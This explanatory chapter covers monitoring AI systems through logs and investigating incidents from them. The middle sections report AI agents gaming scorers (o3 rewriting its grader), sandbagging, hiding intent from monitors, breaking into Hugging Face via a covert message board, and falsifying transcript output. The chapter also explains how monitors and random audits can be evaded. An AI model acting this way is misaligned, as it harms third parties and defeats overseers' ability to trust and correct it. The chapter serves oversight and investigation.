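A tamper-evident log does little for loan applicants if nobody reads it until one of them sues. By monitoring the log while the system runs, the lender can find a fault after, say, 50 bad refusals instead of 5,000. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) treats monitoring as a separate practice from auditing after the fact.

The lender's staff start by listing warning signs and choosing the level at which each one triggers an alert. Software calculates the figures from the log every day. A reviewer reads the entries behind each alert, along with a random sample of entries that triggered none. If the reviewer finds a fault, it goes to someone with the authority to suspend the model and correct its decisions. The reviewer then records the alert, the finding and the action, including the reason for any decision to do nothing. With invented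 levels, the list might start like this:

| Warning sign | Daily calculation | Alert when |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual refusal rate | Refusals divided by applications | Below 38.5% or above 41.5% |
| Officers who have stopped checking | Share of reviews that took under ten seconds | Above 20% |
| Missing entries | Refusal letters sent, minus refusals in the log | Not zero |
| Unapproved settings | Cut-off in each entry, compared with the approved one | Any difference |

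If nobody had approved the new cut-off of 0.50, the last check would have raised an alert on 10 March, two days before the lender refused application 58213. The check for missing entries matters because most other alerts stop when the software stops saving entries, which can make it look as if the system is running without problems.

### Drift and single events

Some faults show up only in overall statistics. Suppose the lender normally refuses 40% of applicants. The daily rate varies by chance, and the typical size of that variation, the standard deviation, is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) for a refusal rate *p* and *n* applications. For 10,000 applications it is 0.49 percentage points. The limits in the table are three standard deviations either side of 40%, and the daily rate would cross them by chance alone about once a year. If 4% of applicants score between 0.45 and 0.50, the new cut-off raises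 the refusal rate to 44% and triggers the alert on the first day.

Small groups are much harder to protect this way. If 100 of the daily applicants belong to one nationality, the same calculation gives limits of about 25% and 55%, so a jump in their refusal rate from 40% to 50% would usually go unnoticed. Pooling 30 days of decisions narrows the limits to about 37% and 43%, which makes the jump obvious, but by then the lender has refused about 300 more people than it would have at the old rate.

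A drift alert can result from a change in the applicants rather than a fault in the model. For example, a recession or a badly aimed advertisement can bring in applicants with more debt. The lender can check for this by rerunning a fixed set of old applications through the model every day. If their scores stay the same, the alert probably reflects a change in the applicants.

Daily averages don't reveal a single harmful event, such as an agent emailing one applicant's bank statements to another applicant. To catch this, the lender needs a rule that checks each event, for example by comparing the recipient's address with the address in the file. Such rules catch only the events that someone anticipated, so the reviewer also reads a random sample.

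### How many entries to read

If one decision in 1,000 is faulty, or about ten a day, the chance that a random sample of *n* decisions contains at least one of them is 1 − 0.999ⁿ. For a sample of 300, the chance is only about 26%, and reading it takes five hours at one entry a minute. To reach 95%, the reviewer has to read about 2,995 entries. Dividing 3 by the fault rate gives a good estimate of the sample size needed for a 95% chance.

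Reading 300 entries a day therefore gives the lender a 95% chance of finding the fault within ten days, by which time the model will have made about 100 wrong decisions. Even if one decision in 100 were faulty, a sample of 300 would contain no faults about 5% of the time, so a reviewer who finds none can't comfortably rule out 100 faulty decisions a day.

The calculation assumes that the reviewer recognises every fault. If the reviewer recognises only half of them, the number of entries needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one doubles to about 5,990. An income copied incorrectly from a payslip is easy to miss, especially if the log doesn't include the payslip.

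### False alarms

Software can check all 10,000 decisions a day, but it raises false alarms. Suppose ten of those decisions are faulty, and a monitor catches 90% of faulty decisions but wrongly flags 1% of sound ones. Each day it would catch nine faulty decisions and flag about 100 sound ones, so only about one in 12 alerts would be real. At ten minutes each, the 109 alerts would take about 18 hours a day to review, which is more than two full-time jobs.

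Reducing false alarms would help the reviewer much more than catching more faults. If the monitor caught 99% of faults, the reviewer would see ten real alerts instead of nine, still among 100 false ones. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would leave nine real alerts and ten false ones, which one person could review in a morning.

Public authorities can have a similar problem with the companies they supervise. *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring* models a regulator and a firm that can redesign its harmful conduct each time it is caught. In the model, extra monitoring changes the firm's behaviour only once the regulator's investment passes a threshold. Below that threshold, extra monitoring may just give the regulator more work.

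### Automated review of agent transcripts

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that agents produce steps faster than their users can meaningfully review them. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds that when several agents share a task, no single log contains the whole chain of reasoning. Companies have therefore started using AI models to review transcripts.

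OpenAI uses a monitor on its own coding agents that reviews each session within 30 minutes of its end, according to LLMBase's *OpenAI Coding Agents Monitoring System Tracks Chain-of-Thought for Misalignment* (2026). IT Brief UK reports that the monitor covered tens of millions of sessions in five months, raising about 1,000 moderate alerts and none at the highest level. That is about seven moderate alerts a day, few enough for the two teams that handled them. Many came from staff deliberately testing the monitor. The monitor also flagged every incident that employees had reported separately. This is encouraging, but employees can report only what they notice, so the comparison can't show how many incidents both they and the monitor missed.

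Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, directly measured how often monitors miss misbehaviour, using transcripts that human reviewers had already labelled. When set to flag 5% of innocent transcripts, the best monitors caught nearly all cases of reward hacking, in which an agent cheats on the scoring of its task. In one case, OpenAI's o3 model rewrote the function that graded its work so that the work always passed. The best monitors caught about 80% of sandbagging cases, in which a model hides what it can do. Researchers typically produced the sandbagging cases by telling a model to sabotage its task, so real ones may look different.

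A 5% false-alarm rate would give the lender about 500 false alerts a day. Hall and Thompson conclude that these monitors are poor at catching nearly every case but very useful for estimating how common bad behaviour is. The estimate needs only a little algebra:

fault rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

The lender's monitor flags 1.089% of decisions, which gives an estimated fault rate of (1.089 − 1) / (90 − 1), or 0.1%. That is correct, but when faults are rare, a small error in the assumed false-alarm rate can distort the estimate. If the true false-alarm rate were 1.05% and the lender assumed 1%, its estimate would be about 0.16%, more than 50% above the real fault rate. The same error would hardly matter if 10% of decisions were faulty.

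Having an AI model read every step is also expensive. In *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces*, Zhang, Yang and Xu (2026) tried to save money by first using simple rules to pick out risky steps, such as an outgoing message soon after the agent has read sensitive data. The AI auditor, Claude Sonnet 5.5, then reads the chosen step with the recent transcript and can block the step before it happens. A transcript is flagged after one verdict of "malicious" or three of "suspicious".

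Claude Sonnet 5.5 also improved the rules and the auditor's instructions over five rounds, using examples of missed attacks and false alarms. It kept a revision only if the change raised a score, which was the catch rate minus the false-alarm rate and a small penalty for computation. Zhang and colleagues then replayed 149 recorded runs of workplace tasks, 81 harmful and 68 harmless, that the model had not seen. They measured computation in tokens, the small pieces of text that models process.

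| Steps the auditor read | Harmful runs flagged | Harmless runs flagged | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 66 of 81 (81.5%) | 8 of 68 (11.8%) | 47,800 |
| Those chosen by the original rules | 30 of 81 (37.0%) | 9 of 68 (13.2%) | 34,000 |
| Those chosen by the improved rules | 59 of 81 (72.8%) | 4 of 68 (5.9%) | 14,600 |

The improved rules cut token use by 69% and halved the false alarms, but they also caused the monitor to miss seven attacks. Token use fell further, by 82% and 86%, in two simulated multi-agent systems, where the monitor caught all 20 attacks and raised no false alarms on 20 harmless runs. Most of that reduction came from harmless runs in which almost nothing triggered the rules. Companies should expect smaller savings in practice, because their agents often do sensitive things for good reasons.

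Anthropic's safety filters sometimes blocked the auditor from processing a transcript, apparently because it contained harmful material. Zhang and colleagues counted each such refusal as a detection, and 14 of the 59 detections were based only on a refusal. Without those 14, the catch rate would be at least 55.6%, since the audits stopped at the refusal and might otherwise have found something later in the run. One refusal went away when the researchers removed the word "silently" from a task about taking screenshots.

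Sending a refused transcript to a person makes sense, since most of the refusals involved harmful runs. But the refusal gives no reason, so the person has to review the transcript from scratch. Hall and Thompson had a bigger problem with two other Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Opus 5, which refused to label any of the logs under the original instructions.

In Zhang and colleagues' test, the rules missed some attacks because the logs identified browser clicks by a number instead of the text on the button. The rules therefore could not distinguish "cancel" from "delete". On another set of 74 runs, the false-alarm rate was 24.2%, four times the rate in the main test. A company would have to measure the rate on its own transcripts before deciding how many reviewers to hire.

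A monitor usually does better when it can read the agent's reasoning as well as its actions. *Truthgate* (2026) cites earlier work in which reading the reasoning raised the detection rate for two kinds of cheating from 60% to 95%. In the same work, models that developers trained too hard against the monitor learned to hide their intentions and kept cheating. The lender's developers should be careful about using the monitor's verdicts to train the agent.

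Condensing transcripts can also save money. *Write Once, Check Many* (2026) proposes turning each transcript into a short ledger that monitors can check against many rules, and advises companies to keep the raw transcripts too.

### Finding decisions that a person should check

Many choices recorded in a transcript are important even though they are not harmful in themselves. For example, an agent analysing loan data might drop all the incomplete records. This may be reasonable, but if poorer applicants leave more boxes blank, it changes the result, and the person who asked for the analysis would want to know.

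*What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI monitors can find such choices and point to the evidence for them. One test uses 100 real coding sessions in which the user later objected to something. The monitor sees the session up to just before the objection and has to identify the decision the user should check, such as deleting saved data during a clean-up. In another test, the researchers altered five behaviours in each of 100 software projects without making any existing test fail. One alteration replaced an exact comparison of answers with a looser comparison of meaning, which changes what a score measures.

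They also built a tool that organises the record before the monitor reads it. For a transcript, it gives each piece of evidence a label and a location, then groups the pieces into what the user asked for, what the agent did and how it responded. It sorts these groups by task and links related ones. This step uses fixed rules rather than an AI model, so the same transcript always gives the same result, and a reviewer can follow each finding back to the original text.

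On the real sessions, all eight monitors found evidence more often with the tool, but even the best two cited at least one correct piece of evidence in only 61 of the 100 sessions, up from 55 without it. For three of the monitors, the average success rate without the tool fell from 67% on the shortest third of sessions to 42% on the longest third. The tool raised the rate on the longest third by about 11 percentage points. Sun and colleagues used models such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, and newer models may do better.

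Some monitors got better at locating the evidence but slightly worse at explaining the decision. Sun and colleagues also added the tool to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, for five research tasks based on known problems. In one, a check that an online service was working had passed because the agent reused an old reply and never contacted the service. Codex disclosed the problem in all five cases with the tool's review and in none without it. The disclosures were specific enough for a user to act on, but five chosen cases can't show how often the review would lead to such disclosures in ordinary work.

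### When the agent expects an audit

The sampling arithmetic assumes that faults are accidental, but an agent that understands it may be audited could behave better or hide what it does. *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* (Gans and Holden, 2026) studies this choice with an economic model. The paper applies the model to a July 2026 incident in which agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity tests broke into parts of the AI company Hugging Face's infrastructure.

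In a simplified version, an agent breaks a rule only if its gain is larger than the penalty it expects:

expected penalty = chance of an audit × chance that the evidence survives × penalty

Suppose the lender's agent earns 10 extra points by marking a payslip as checked without opening it. A penalty for an AI agent is a deduction from the score it is trained to maximise.

| Chance of an audit | Chance that the evidence survives | Penalty | Expected penalty | Enough to deter? |
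|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80% | 300 | 12 | Yes |
| 5% | 40% | 300 | 6 | No |
| 5% | 40% | 600 | 12 | Yes |
| 100% | 0% | 1,000,000 | 0 | No |

Unlike a human employer, a provider can set the penalty for a violation as high as it likes, so rare audits can be enough to deter the agent as long as some evidence survives. But if a violation earns the agent 10 points and it loses only 4 by erasing all the evidence, it still gains 6, and no penalty or number of audits will deter it. The provider then has to make the violation less rewarding or the evidence harder to erase, for example by keeping the log where the agent can't reach it.

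More audits can also make the statistics misleading. Agents that still break the rules have more reason to hide it, so the share of violations that the provider catches may fall. If the chance of an audit rises from 5% to 10% while the chance that evidence survives drops from 80% to 30%, the provider catches 3% of violations instead of 4%. A manager who sees fewer detections might wrongly conclude that the agents are behaving better.

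Random audits work only if the agent cannot find out in advance which runs the provider will audit. Suppose an agent gains 10 points by breaking a rule and can give up 4 points to learn whether a run will be audited. It then breaks the rule only when no audit is coming, so the size of the penalty no longer matters. The provider would have to audit at least 60% of runs to make this unprofitable. The provider can avoid the problem by choosing which runs to audit after the agent has finished.

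The penalty must also be able to exceed the reward for the task. If a task has no legitimate solution and the worst punishment for cheating is losing the credit for it, an agent gets nothing whether it stops or is caught cheating, so it has nothing to lose by cheating. Gans and Holden suggest giving credit for stopping. In the lender's case, the agent could earn points for reporting that a payslip is unreadable.

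Gans and Holden's model is theoretical, and they did not test it on deployed agents. It assumes that an agent weighs gains against penalties, and they acknowledge that a stated penalty may not change what an agent prefers.

Experiments suggest that larger fines cannot fully make up for rare audits. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained small language models with an automatic scorer that the models could learn to exploit. They audited some answers with a better scorer and imposed fines for those the first scorer had overrated. A 2% chance of a fine of 100 has the same expected value as a 20% chance of a fine of 10, but in the experiments frequent small fines improved the answers, while rare large ones barely beat having no audits. This is probably because a model in training learns from the fines it receives and cannot read the audit policy. The researchers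 also found preliminary evidence that models learned to stay just below the level that triggered a targeted audit, which is a reason to keep some audits random.

Agents may also learn from what happens to others. *Mean field games as a tool for AI safety* (2026) argues that deterrence wears off unless agents sometimes see misbehavior actually get detected. It notes that agents in the Hugging Face incident watched others attack for days without consequence.

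### How alert handling fails

The simplest failure is that nobody is responsible for an alert. The lender's monitor might send alerts to a shared mailbox that the risk team, the engineers and the software supplier can all read, and each may assume that another is dealing with them. Every type of alert needs a named person, a deputy and a deadline, and any alert still open at the deadline should go to someone more senior. The lender can quickly check whether this is working by listing the alerts still open after a week.

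Another is to raise the threshold until the alerts become manageable. Suppose the lender's team, tired of 109 alerts a day, makes the monitor stricter so that it flags 0.2% of sound decisions and catches half of the faulty ones. The team now gets about 25 alerts a day, and a larger share of them are real. But five faulty decisions a day now slip through instead of one, and only the random sample could reveal the increase. The change may still be right if the team was ignoring most of the 109 alerts, but the lender should first estimate the extra misses and log who approved the change. Otherwise an investigator will see a drop in alerts without knowing that the lender caused it.

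Reviewers also get careless when they never learn whether they were right. Since 100 of the 109 alerts are false, someone who dismissed them all without reading them would be correct 92% of the time. Feedback is especially hard to get on loan decisions because a bad approval may take a year to lead to a missed payment, and the lender will probably never find out whether a refused applicant would have repaid.

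The lender can tell reviewers about later complaints, reversed decisions and missed payments in the cases they closed. It can also add a few cases with known faults to the queue each week and count how many the reviewers catch. If the monitor flags 90% of faults and reviewers miss four out of ten of those, together they catch about 54%.

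## Reconstructing an incident from logs

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. NTSB used the car's logs to work out what the software had done in the last seconds:

| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detected Herzberg, and the software classified her as a vehicle. The car was doing 44 mph. |
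| 5.2 to 2.7 | The software switched between "vehicle" and "other". |
| 2.6 | It classified her as a bicycle. |
| 1.2 | It recognised that she was in the car's path, and began a one-second delay before taking any action. |
| 0.2 | The delay ended, an alarm sounded and the car began to slow down. |
| 0.02 | The human operator took the steering wheel. |

Video could show that the car hardly slowed, but not whether the software had failed to detect Herzberg or had detected her and failed to act. The log showed the NTSB that the software had detected her more than five seconds before the crash. Each time it reclassified her, it stopped using her earlier movements to predict her path. Uber had added the one-second delay to keep the car from braking for false alarms.

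Investigators needed other records to explain the operator's part. A camera inside the car had filmed her looking down, and the streaming service Hulu had a record of a television programme playing on her account.

An investigation of the refused loan would follow much the same steps:

1. Freeze deletion in every system that might hold part of the record, including the provider's.
2. Copy the logs before engineers repair anything, hash the copies and give the hashes to an outsider.
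3. Set the scope by choosing the dates, systems and questions, and write down who chose them.
4. Build a timeline that includes what people did, such as the change to the cut-off.
5. Check the timeline against records held by others, such as the credit bureau's list of requests.
6. Test rival explanations by asking what the logs would contain if each one were true.
7. State what remains unknown, including which records are missing and which questions nobody was allowed to investigate.

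### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, agents in an internal OpenAI evaluation broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were not a deployed product, but the incident is a useful example because outsiders read the agents' transcripts and published their methods. OpenAI had asked METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI, to examine the agents' behaviour. The results appeared on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's technical report.

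In the test, called ExploitGym, an agent has to break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a hidden piece of data, the flag, as proof. Some tasks are impossible because the specified flaw doesn't give access to the flag. OpenAI meant the agents to work alone and without internet access, but the agents could install software from a shared internal store. They discovered they could leave each other messages there by creating folders with the messages as names.

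About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on this improvised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). OpenAI's report adds that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

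### Preserving the evidence

Responders have to stop an attack quickly, but their repairs can destroy evidence. OpenAI faced this problem even before the intrusion. On 5 July it found that agents had taken over the software store, so it took the store offline and preserved its storage. It then started a blank replacement with none of the old messages. Wijk and colleagues saw only one transcript from before the replacement.

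OpenAI copied the new message board on 20 July, a week after the attack on Hugging Face ended. By 19 July, agents had gained administrator access to the computers that ran the store holding the messages, so they could have edited or deleted messages before OpenAI made the copy. Wijk and colleagues found agents that tried to do this but none that succeeded. They think significant changes are unlikely but can't rule them out. They could have been much more certain with a log of changes to the store, if its top hash had been sent every hour to a machine the agents could not reach.

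The transcripts also had gaps. An agent's container, the isolated environment it worked in, sometimes reset to an earlier state, which erased the latest part of its transcript. Wijk and colleagues estimate that these resets erased the record of 3% to 4% of what the agents did after they found the message board.

### Access and scope

The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits and interviewed nine researchers in some depth. They could ask for data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. OpenAI had locked away the unreleased research model behind about 95% of the agents in the attack after the incident, so the investigators could not run it or test whether it would attack again under slightly different conditions.

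OpenAI set the period as 26 June to 13 July, and the two sides agreed on seven questions about which models took part, what they did and why. The agreement did not cover the quality of OpenAI's safeguards or its own investigation. It also excluded earlier message boards, which agents had used in training since May, and the attack on OpenAI's own systems after 13 July.

OpenAI supplied about 80 transcripts on the first visit and about 200 more later, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. To test whether these were enough, Wijk and colleagues took 15 messages about the Hugging Face attack from a random sample of the board and looked in the transcripts for the agents that had written them. They found only three. OpenAI repeated the test with a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity.

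OpenAI then provided 1,196 more transcripts, chosen by a simple search for the message board's address, bringing the total to about 1,300. The investigators repeated the test with 100 random messages. They traced 93 to the exact action that produced them and linked six more to an agent in the set, leaving one unexplained. If only 95% of messages had come from agents in the set, a sample of 100 would have contained at most one unexplained message only about 4% of the time.

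Any investigator with two overlapping records, such as the lender's refusal letters and its log, can use this test. But it can't find events missing from both. Some agents passed files through outside services, and a sample of messages from the main board would not reveal those transfers.

### Building the timeline

The transcripts gave approximate start and end times for each run but no times for individual actions. Wijk and colleagues looked for moments when an agent happened to learn the time, for instance by asking its computer for the date, and estimated the times in between by counting steps. If step 100 happened at 10:00 and step 160 at 10:30, they would place step 120 at 10:10. This works well when steps take about the same time. But if step 101 took 20 minutes and the other steps were equally long, step 120 happened at about 10:23.

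The investigators checked the method by hiding some known times and estimating them. They also compared their estimates with exact times that OpenAI retrieved for 20 actions. Most estimates were accurate, but when two agents made similar discoveries close together in time, the investigators could not always be sure which came first.

The two reports agree closely on the main events:

| Event (UTC) | Wijk and colleagues | OpenAI |
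|---|---|---|
| An agent finds Hugging Face users' credentials online, 10 July | About 09:40 | 09:41 |
| A malicious dataset makes a Hugging Face server disclose files, 11 July | About 04:40 | 04:38 |
| An agent runs its own command on a Hugging Face server, 11 July | About 16:00 | 16:07 |

This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because both timelines draw on OpenAI's data. They also differ on the first event, where Wijk and colleagues write that the agent found two working credentials and OpenAI counts 14. The difference hardly affects the overall account, but Hugging Face would need the right number to be sure it had cancelled every credential.

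### Matching Hugging Face's records

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken into its systems. OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer worried about its data, without knowing that OpenAI's own agents were responsible. On 19 July, OpenAI's security software raised an alert about unusual activity in its research systems. On 20 July, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored in an outside account.

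Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after its own break-in. Its investigators had also found the same outside account and the network name of OpenAI's software store. One shared credential might have been a coincidence, since the agents had found some credentials on the public internet, but the three matches together made a connection hard to doubt.

Neither company could easily have established this alone. Hugging Face's records showed what the intruder did on its servers but not why. OpenAI had transcripts of the agents' reasoning but had not connected them with the break-in. Hugging Face's records also helped establish how the attack ended. The company reported cutting off access on 13 July, and the transcripts show agents finding that day that their credentials no longer worked.

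### False output in genuine transcripts

The agents believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail them for cheating, so they looked for ways to falsify the record. Some learned to make the transcript show one command while their computer ran another. At least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the set, contain false output of this kind. In one test, the command shown in the transcript should have printed "REAL" and then paused, but the recorded output was "SPOOFTEST", with no pause.

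A hash chain would not have revealed this, because the output was already false when the software logged it. Wijk and colleagues found it by searching for output that did not fit the command and for reasoning in which agents discussed the trick. An agent also had to set up the deception first, and its transcript recorded those steps. A network log outside the agent's control could have provided another check on commands that contacted other computers.

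All the cases they found were small tests and easy to spot. They can't rule out a more skilful falsification, which would be harder to find, but they would expect to see some attempts of intermediate skill if agents had reached that level. Their automated search also missed a known case, which suggests the true number is above 96.

OpenAI's report, by contrast, says that models tried to tamper with their records but that no observed attempt "affected the logs that our graders or monitors ultimately see". This may mean only that no agent changed an entry after the system had saved it. Wijk and colleagues found no successful case of that either. But the transcripts they read contain false output, which a monitor reading the same transcripts would also see. Neither report explains why the two accounts differ.

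### Why the agents attacked

OpenAI describes the attack on Hugging Face mainly as an attempt to steal solutions to the test. Wijk and colleagues think most agents were looking for information about the scorer. They had an AI model classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It classified 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or in records of other attempts. Many agents were counted in both groups, so the counts don't show which motive was the main one.

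The order of events is more useful for choosing between the explanations. Within hours of starting the message board, the agents had worked out how the test generated its flags and could produce the right one for any task. They kept going because they thought the scorer would reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. Agents seeking only answers should have stopped once they had them, so this behavior fits the second explanation better, although Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check the classifications in detail.

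The agents were apparently mistaken about how strict the scorer was. As Wijk and colleagues understand it, OpenAI's version of the test did not check transcripts, and an agent could have passed by submitting the flag. Nobody could have learned this from the agents' reasoning, in which they repeatedly and confidently described a strict scorer. An investigator therefore also needs the settings of the system around the agent.

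Why the attack faded is less clear. Around 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including the most important coordinators. They might have used up their computing budgets, or something outside might have shut them down. Wijk and colleagues favour the second explanation because so many agents stopped together and none had mentioned a shared deadline, but they did not examine the ends of those transcripts and do not know the cause. Someone with only Hugging Face's records might conclude that its lockout on 13 July ended the attack, but most of the activity had already died down by then.

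### Using AI to read the transcripts

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, far too much for three people to read in six days. The investigators gave most of the analysis to agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. The agents searched all the transcripts for 12 kinds of behaviour, such as deceiving people or tampering with records. They rated each example from 1 to 5 and wrote reports on the most important ones. The investigators then checked selected passages by hand.

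The analysis used about $400,000 of computing credit, or roughly $300 per transcript. OpenAI provided the credit for free, and METR took no other payment. The analysis agents produced well over a thousand pages, which were themselves hard to check. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts.

The analysis agents could also be too sympathetic. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, with a harmless-sounding description. The first analysis agent did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second suggested that the first might have been too harsh, partly because other agents on the message board had approved the change.

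GPT-5.6 Sol also had a conflict of interest, since about 5% of the agents in the attack ran on it. Wijk and colleagues noticed no lies in its analysis but are not confident they would have detected them. Having another developer's model analyse a sample of the same transcripts would be a sensible precaution, though that model might miss some of the same things.

### Warnings that OpenAI already had

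The two reports agree that agents from two models used the message board, that impossible tasks drove many of them to it, and that they rarely tried to deceive people. Only Wijk and colleagues estimate how many agents took part and how complete the transcripts are. Only OpenAI covers the security failures, the later attack on its own systems and the months before July. Its timeline shows that staff had seen parts of the problem several times:

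- Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and cases of agents reaching the internet without permission.
- On 27 June, security software detected agents scanning the research network. Staff traced this to ExploitGym and to the use of the software store as a message board. The on-call team advised that the test did not need to stop.
- On 5 July, after heavy use by agents had crashed the store, staff found an administrator account that nobody had authorised. They replaced the store and blocked the flaw, and testing resumed on 7 July.

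Agents reached the internet again just after midnight on 8 July. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response had not understood the significance of the message board. It accepts that, with hindsight, some of these signals could have led to an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes them more bluntly as signs the company missed and failed to act on.

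Different people had different pieces of the information, so an investigator should put alerts, staff messages and decisions on the same timeline as the agents' actions. A timeline built only from transcripts would include the network scan on 27 June but not the decision to let the test continue.

OpenAI also says that its current monitoring, which reads the models' reasoning, would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, since the agents discussed their plans openly. But the company improved its searches after learning what to look for, so success on this incident is weak evidence that the monitoring would catch a different one.

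### Objections to the access terms

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the investigators' report, apart from a general description of the scope and terms. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the models' reasoning, while the private version had more than 100. It also removed figures and details about how it had trained the main model. Wijk and colleagues state that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where noted.

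Some readers objected strongly in comments on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, a LessWrong forum post about the report. One thought the team was far too small and the scope too narrow, and called it unacceptable to rely on a model that had taken part in the attack. Another argued that nobody should call the report independent, because OpenAI could edit it and could refuse access next time. That commenter wanted a neutral body to have the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has, guaranteed by law if necessary.

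Two experts quoted by Common Dreams similarly called for a federal body that can compel companies to hand over documents and give testimony. They pointed out that, as far as they knew, everyone who had examined the incident had done so with OpenAI's consent. Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) published a letter of 9 September asking whether OpenAI had restricted METR and Redwood's access to any information, with a reply due by 24 September.

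According to the investigators' report, OpenAI invited them back twice, answered their questions openly and eventually supplied most of the data they wanted. It had declined a broader request on 3 August because collecting everything would have taken much longer. Wijk and colleagues admit that they worried about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

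The investigators discovered the false command output only on their third visit, so a report written after the first would have missed it. But OpenAI could have ended their access after the first visit, and they could not have insisted on more. The limits on scope probably matter more than the redactions, because readers can see where the report omits a detail but have only OpenAI's account of the attack on its own systems after 13 July.

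### Incidents at other companies

METR says Anthropic has reported similar incidents, in which agents escaped their test environments to cheat on tasks (The Decoder, *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*). OECD's *AI Agents Escape Containment and Hack External Systems, Prompting Congressional Scrutiny* (2026), a machine-written summary, describes agents from Anthropic and OpenAI breaking into outside companies' systems during security tests.

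Hugging Face noticed its intruder and kept records that OpenAI could match against its own. An organisation that has not noticed an intrusion has no reason to stop deleting old logs, and by the time the developer contacts it, the developer's transcripts may be the only record left. These show what the agent sent and received, but not everything that happened inside the other organisation's systems. A developer that finds signs of a break-in should therefore tell the affected organisation immediately, before finishing its own investigation.

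METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, compiled for a report covering February to March 2026, collects 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. Twenty-one came from Anthropic's system cards, which contain test results for its models. In five cases, the agent took steps that could have fooled a user even on closer inspection. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its transcript or other logs.

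That finding was good news for investigators, but the collection could include only incidents that someone had detected and reported, so it would miss any agent that erased all the evidence. The finding also predates the July intrusion, in which agents put false output into their transcripts. In a post of 6 October 2026 listed in METR's *Updates*, METR warns that AIs are starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and recommends protecting the tools used to observe them as critical security infrastructure.

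## Giving logs to regulators, auditors and courts

The holder of an unaltered log can still mislead an investigator by handing over only part of the relevant record, which is called selective disclosure. Suppose a regulator asks the lender about application 58213. The lender hands over the application's entry with a valid inclusion proof, but leaves out the 10 March entry showing that an engineer raised the cut-off. Nothing in the extract is false, but the regulator will take the refusal for a routine one.

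| Form | What the lender might do | A possible sign |
|---|---|---|
| Denying that a record exists | Report that it has no entry for the application | The applicant has a refusal letter |
| Omitting an episode | Describe the refusal but not the new cut-off | The refusal rate jumped on 10 March |
| Supplying a favourable extract | Pick 300 well-handled cases and call them typical | The lender chose the sample |
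| Redacting | Black out the cut-off as a trade secret | The black bars cover the disputed point |
| Delaying | Deliver the log a few days before a hearing | Several earlier deliveries lacked what the court ordered |
| Supplying unreadable data | Send a raw file that only its own software can open | Its own staff use a readable version |

Companies often hand over incomplete logs for honest reasons. A hospital should not send a court the files of patients unrelated to the case, and large organisations sometimes lose records. An outsider usually can't tell from the incomplete logs alone whether the company was careful, careless or dishonest.

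A company can delay disclosure even while handing over a large number of documents. In a Florida lawsuit over a Tesla crash, the court issued disclosure orders in September and November 2023. According to CleanTechnica (2025), Tesla produced 200 pages on 21 March 2025 and another 5,000 ten days later, but none were the internal test reports that the plaintiffs had requested. On 25 July, four days before a hearing on whether to punish the company, it produced 123,000 pages, which Electrek reports the judge called "virtually useless". One person reading a page a minute, eight hours a day, would need 256 days to read them. The judge found that Tesla had disregarded the orders wilfully or deliberately. A company could do the same with agent transcripts, which are much longer than test reports.

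### Tesla and the missing crash record

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with the Autopilot driver-assistance system on. When he looked away to pick up a dropped phone, the car hit a parked vehicle and then a couple, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo.

After a crash, a Tesla packs data from its cameras and other systems into a file called a snapshot and uploads it to the company. Tesla can use the snapshot to make a video of what the car detected and what it was planning to do. Thadani and Siddiqui report in a Washington Post story, *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash*, that in this case the car uploaded the snapshot within moments and Tesla's server confirmed receiving it. The car then marked its own copy for deletion, as Teslas normally do. Marking a file this way lets the computer reuse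 the space, but the data stays until something overwrites it.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| About June 2019 | A Florida Highway Patrol investigator takes two of the car's control units to a Tesla service centre. A technician copies some data and tells him that it is corrupted. |
| May 2023 | The plaintiffs start asking for the crash data and the video. Tesla finds footage from the front camera and diagnostic logs, but no snapshot. |
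| May 2024 | Tesla tells the court that it has no log data beyond what it has already produced. |
| August 2024 | The plaintiffs get the control units from the Highway Patrol. |
| October 2024 | An outside expert finds the snapshot, and the server's confirmation, in a copy of one unit's contents. |

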